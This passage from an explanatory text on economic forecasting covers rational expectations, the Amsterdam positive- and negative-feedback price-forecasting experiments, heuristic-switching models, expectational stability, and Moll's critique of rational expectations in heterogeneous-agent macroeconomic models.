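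Conlisk points out that competition puts much less pressure on individuals than on firms. A shopper who wastes money has a lower standard of living but stays in the market. Practice can't always correct mistakes either, since a young person planning a lifetime's saving gets only one try. Conlisk compares this person to a beginner taking a first shot on a warped, moving billiard table.

### Rational expectations

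In 1961 the economist John Muth extended the assumption of rationality to forecasts. He proposed that people's expectations "are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory", an idea now known as rational expectations. Under this hypothesis, chance events can still make forecasts wrong, but the errors are not systematic. Unrelated individual mistakes do little harm because they largely cancel out. If six people's forecasts are each typically off by 6, with no tendency to be too high or too low, their average is typically off by about 2.4.

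The idea grew out of a project Muth had worked on with Simon. The team wanted to help factories plan production when future sales were uncertain. They assumed that costs followed a simple quadratic formula, so a planner needed only the expected level of sales, not the full probability distribution. Simon considered this satisficing, a good enough answer to a simplified problem, while Muth saw it as a model of perfect rationality. Simon objected that the shortcut is optimal only if costs really follow the formula, and suggested that "consistent expectations" would be a less misleading name for Muth's idea.

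Conlisk lists several surveys in which people's forecasts of inflation and other variables failed tests of rational expectations. But outside the laboratory, it is often hard to say what the rational forecast would have been. In an experiment, researchers can choose the equation that determines the price.

### Two markets with the same rational forecast

In *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues put 78 people, mostly students, into 13 groups of six at the University of Amsterdam. For 50 rounds, each person forecast the next price, and their group's six forecasts then determined that price.

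In six of the groups, people advised producers, who supply more when they expect a high price and so push the price down. This is negative feedback:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

In the other seven, they advised traders, who buy more when they expect a high price and so push it up. This is positive feedback:

price = 20/21 × (3 + average forecast) + noise.

The noise was rarely more than 1 in either direction. People knew roughly how their market worked but not its equation, and they could see past prices and their own forecasts but not anyone else's. If everybody forecasts 60, the price in both markets is 60 apart from the noise, so 60 is the rational-expectations forecast.

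Suppose the average forecast is 50. With negative feedback, the price is 20/21 × 73, or about 69.5. With positive feedback, it is 20/21 × 53, or about 50.5.

In the negative-feedback markets, prices swung widely at first but settled near 60, mostly within ten rounds. *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2006) reports that after this early phase, average prices in all six of these markets were statistically indistinguishable from the rational-expectations prediction. This was true of none of the seven positive-feedback markets. In most of those, the price drifted slowly above and below 60, and some came close to it only towards the end.

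Yet most people in the positive-feedback markets were forecasting within 5% of the price by the fourth round, compared with the eighth in the other markets. The people in the positive-feedback markets were agreeing on a wrong price, which their own forecasts sustained.

The reason is that a shared mistake costs people much more under negative feedback than under positive feedback. If all six people forecast 50 under negative feedback, they miss the price by 19.5 and earn nothing, because only forecasts within 7 of the price earn money. Under positive feedback, the same forecasts miss by only 0.5, about the typical size of the noise, and earn more than 99% of the maximum.

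Competition wouldn't correct this mistake. Suppose one person in a positive-feedback market forecasts 60, the rational-expectations price, while the other five forecast 50. The price is then 52.1, so the five earn about 91% of the maximum and she earns nothing. Her best forecast would have been 50.6. As in the guessing game, the equilibrium answer is a bad choice when others are far from it.

Heemeijer and colleagues also checked whether individual errors cancelled out. They split each group's squared errors into a part that all six people shared and a part from differences between them. The shared part averaged more than 60% of the total in both kinds of market, whereas it would be about 17% if the six people's errors were unrelated. Some of the shared part is noise nobody could have foreseen, so the figure overstates how far people made the same mistakes.

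Simple formulas based on recent prices and a person's own recent forecasts described 71 of the 78 people well. Under negative feedback, people typically forecast a price between the last price and 60, although nobody had told them that 60 was special. Under positive feedback, they tended to follow trends.

Trends can be self-fulfilling when feedback is positive. Suppose the price has just risen from 50 to 52, and everybody expects it to rise again by 90% as much, to 53.8. The price then rises to 54.1. If everyone kept using this rule, the price would overshoot 60 and then swing from one side of it to the other about every 15 rounds, with each swing about a third the size of the one before.

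### Rules that gain followers

In 2012 Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes published a heuristic-switching model to explain how people come to use such rules. It has four forecasting rules:

- An adaptive rule moves the last forecast part of the way towards the last price.
- A weak trend rule takes the last price and adds a fraction of its latest change.
- A strong trend rule adds more than the whole change.
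- An anchoring rule starts halfway between the last price and the average of all past prices, then adds the latest change.

Each rule has a score U, which falls when the rule forecasts badly:

new U = η × old U − (latest forecast error)²,

where η, between 0 and 1, determines how long past errors count. The share of people using a rule then changes as follows:

new share = k × old share + (1 − k) × e^(λU) / (sum of e^(λU) for all the rules).

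A fraction k of people keep their old rule without thinking about it. The rest use logit choice to pick a rule instead of an action.

The kind of feedback affects which forecasting rule spreads. In a two-rule example, half the people use an adaptive rule, which moves their previous forecast halfway to the last price, and half use a trend rule, which adds the latest price change to the last price. Suppose that under positive feedback the price has just risen from 50 to 52, and the adaptive group had forecast 51. The adaptive group now forecasts 51.5, the trend followers forecast 54, and the price is 53.1. The trend followers are closer, so if past scores are equal and λ is 0.5, about 70% of those who reconsider choose the trend rule.

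Suppose that, under negative feedback, the price has just fallen from 64 to 57, when the adaptive group expected 63. The adaptive group now forecasts 60, the trend followers forecast 50, and the next price turns out to be 64.8. The trend followers miss by almost 15 and the adaptive group by less than 5, so almost everyone who reconsiders their rule chooses the adaptive one.

Anufriev and Hommes tested the model on earlier asset-market experiments by predicting each price from the ones before it. Overall, it predicted better than both rational expectations and models in which everyone always uses the same simple rule. With the same settings for every group, it could also produce steady convergence in some markets and lasting swings in others, depending on the first few prices.

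This is good evidence that people switch rules, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers chose the four rules partly by looking at how people forecast in the same experiments. Prices in these markets also move smoothly, so a model that uses the last few prices already has much of the information needed to predict the next one.

### How much do a few naive people matter?

In 1985, John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman found that when some people are naive and others are fully rational, the outcome depends on whether actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. With complements, each person wants to do more of something when others do more of it, and with substitutes, each wants to do less. Heemeijer and colleagues apply this distinction to their markets, where forecasts are complements under positive feedback and substitutes under negative feedback.

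We can use the two price equations to see how much difference this makes. Suppose some people always forecast 50, while the rest know the equation, know how many naive people there are, and forecast the price correctly. Leaving out the noise, the price is:

| Share of people who always forecast 50 | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| One in six | 60.9 | 52.3 |
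| Half | 63.2 | 50.9 |
| Everyone | 69.5 | 50.5 |

Rational people offset part of the naive people's mistake under negative feedback, much as players who thought further ahead did in the market-entry game, but they magnify it under positive feedback. If one person in six then forecasts 10 too low, the price falls by 7.7, because the other five earn more by lowering their forecasts too than by forecasting 60. So even perfectly rational people don't correct others' mistakes when they gain by going along with them.

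Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran found a similar contrast in an experiment where people set prices and knew in advance that the money supply would change. Prices reached the new equilibrium much faster when they were strategic substitutes than when they were complements.

Markets with positive feedback may be more stable if people look further ahead. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, shows theoretically that feedback in an asset market weakens as traders forecast further ahead, which should make prices less volatile. Their laboratory results support this prediction.

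### Which rational expectation?

The Amsterdam markets each have only one rational-expectations price, but some models have several. Suppose a government prints money to pay its bills. When people expect higher inflation they hold less money, so the government has to print more. If people expect inflation of e per cent, suppose actual inflation is

2 + e²/12.5 per cent.

If everybody expects inflation of 2.5%, it is 2.5%, and the same is true of 10%. Both are rational expectations, so the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

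If people learn adaptively, revising their expectations toward the inflation they observe, the outcome depends on what they expect at the start. If they expect 9%, inflation is about 8.5%, so they lower their expectations and inflation falls further, eventually to 2.5%. If they expect 11%, inflation is 11.7% and keeps rising. The dividing line is 10%, like the one between 7 and 8 in the continental divide game, and history determines which side people start on.

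The economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja turned this idea into a general test called expectational stability. When people forecast a single number, an equilibrium passes if a small rise in expectations raises the outcome by a smaller amount. In the example, when expected inflation rises by one point, actual inflation rises by about 0.4 points near the lower equilibrium and 1.6 points near the higher one, so only the lower one passes. In many models, people who forecast by averaging past data, or by fitting a straight line to it, can settle only on an equilibrium that passes. Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder ran laboratory economies with a high and a low inflation equilibrium, and inflation tended towards the low one.

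The test doesn't show how long learning takes. Both Amsterdam markets pass, because a one-point rise in forecasts raises the price by 0.95 under positive feedback and lowers it by 0.95 under negative feedback. Suppose everybody first guesses 50 and then always forecasts the average of that guess and all past prices. Under negative feedback they forecast 59.8 in the second round, but under positive feedback their forecast is still only about 51.5 in round 50.

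### Forecasting everyone's wealth

In the Amsterdam markets, anyone who knew the equation could have found the rational forecast with one line of algebra. The rational forecast is much harder to find in the many macroeconomic models that now include households with different wealth and incomes. In *The trouble with rational expectations in heterogeneous agent models*, Moll (2025) argues that economists should replace the assumption of rational expectations about prices in such models.

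To decide how much to save, a household needs to forecast interest rates. These rates depend on how much everyone else saves, and rich and poor households save differently. A household with rational expectations therefore has to forecast how the whole distribution of wealth will change, and have a plan for every distribution that might arise. Sorting just 100 households into ten wealth brackets gives about 4.3 trillion possible distributions. In the models, wealth varies continuously, so the number is infinite. Economists write this problem as the Master equation. Even the best computing methods struggle to solve it, so Moll finds it implausible that ordinary households do.

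A defender of the as-if view can reply that households may not need to. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found that households in a standard model of this kind could forecast almost perfectly by tracking only average wealth. This is a good reply where the average is enough, but the average may not be enough in a financial crisis, when it matters a great deal who is in debt. Few households also live through enough crises to learn from them.

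Moll's three criteria for a replacement are that researchers can compute the model, that its expectations fit the evidence on what people expect, and that those expectations can change when government policy does. Candidates include using people's survey answers and letting households learn to forecast interest rates directly from past data. In *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, Moll and the mathematician Lenya Ryzhik show that such learning avoids the Master equation when the distribution affects households only through a few prices. In 2026 Moll and a team of machine-learning researchers published a way to compute models in which people see only part of what is happening in the economy.

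Other critics think the problem is more basic than computation. *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations*, an essay by a co-author of economist Roman Frydman, traces the problem to the premise that people can know the probabilities of everything that might happen. On this view, a household with unlimited computing power still couldn't have rational expectations in Muth's sense, because nobody can know in advance all the ways the economy will change.

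Moll's argument shows that households can't calculate rational expectations, but not how far their forecasts will be from rational ones. The Amsterdam experiments suggest that this depends on the market. If households save more when they expect high interest rates, their saving pushes rates down. Under this kind of negative feedback, students who didn't know the equation that determined the price soon forecast about as well as rational expectations would. House and share prices are more worrying, because people who expect them to rise have a reason to buy, and their buying helps push prices up.
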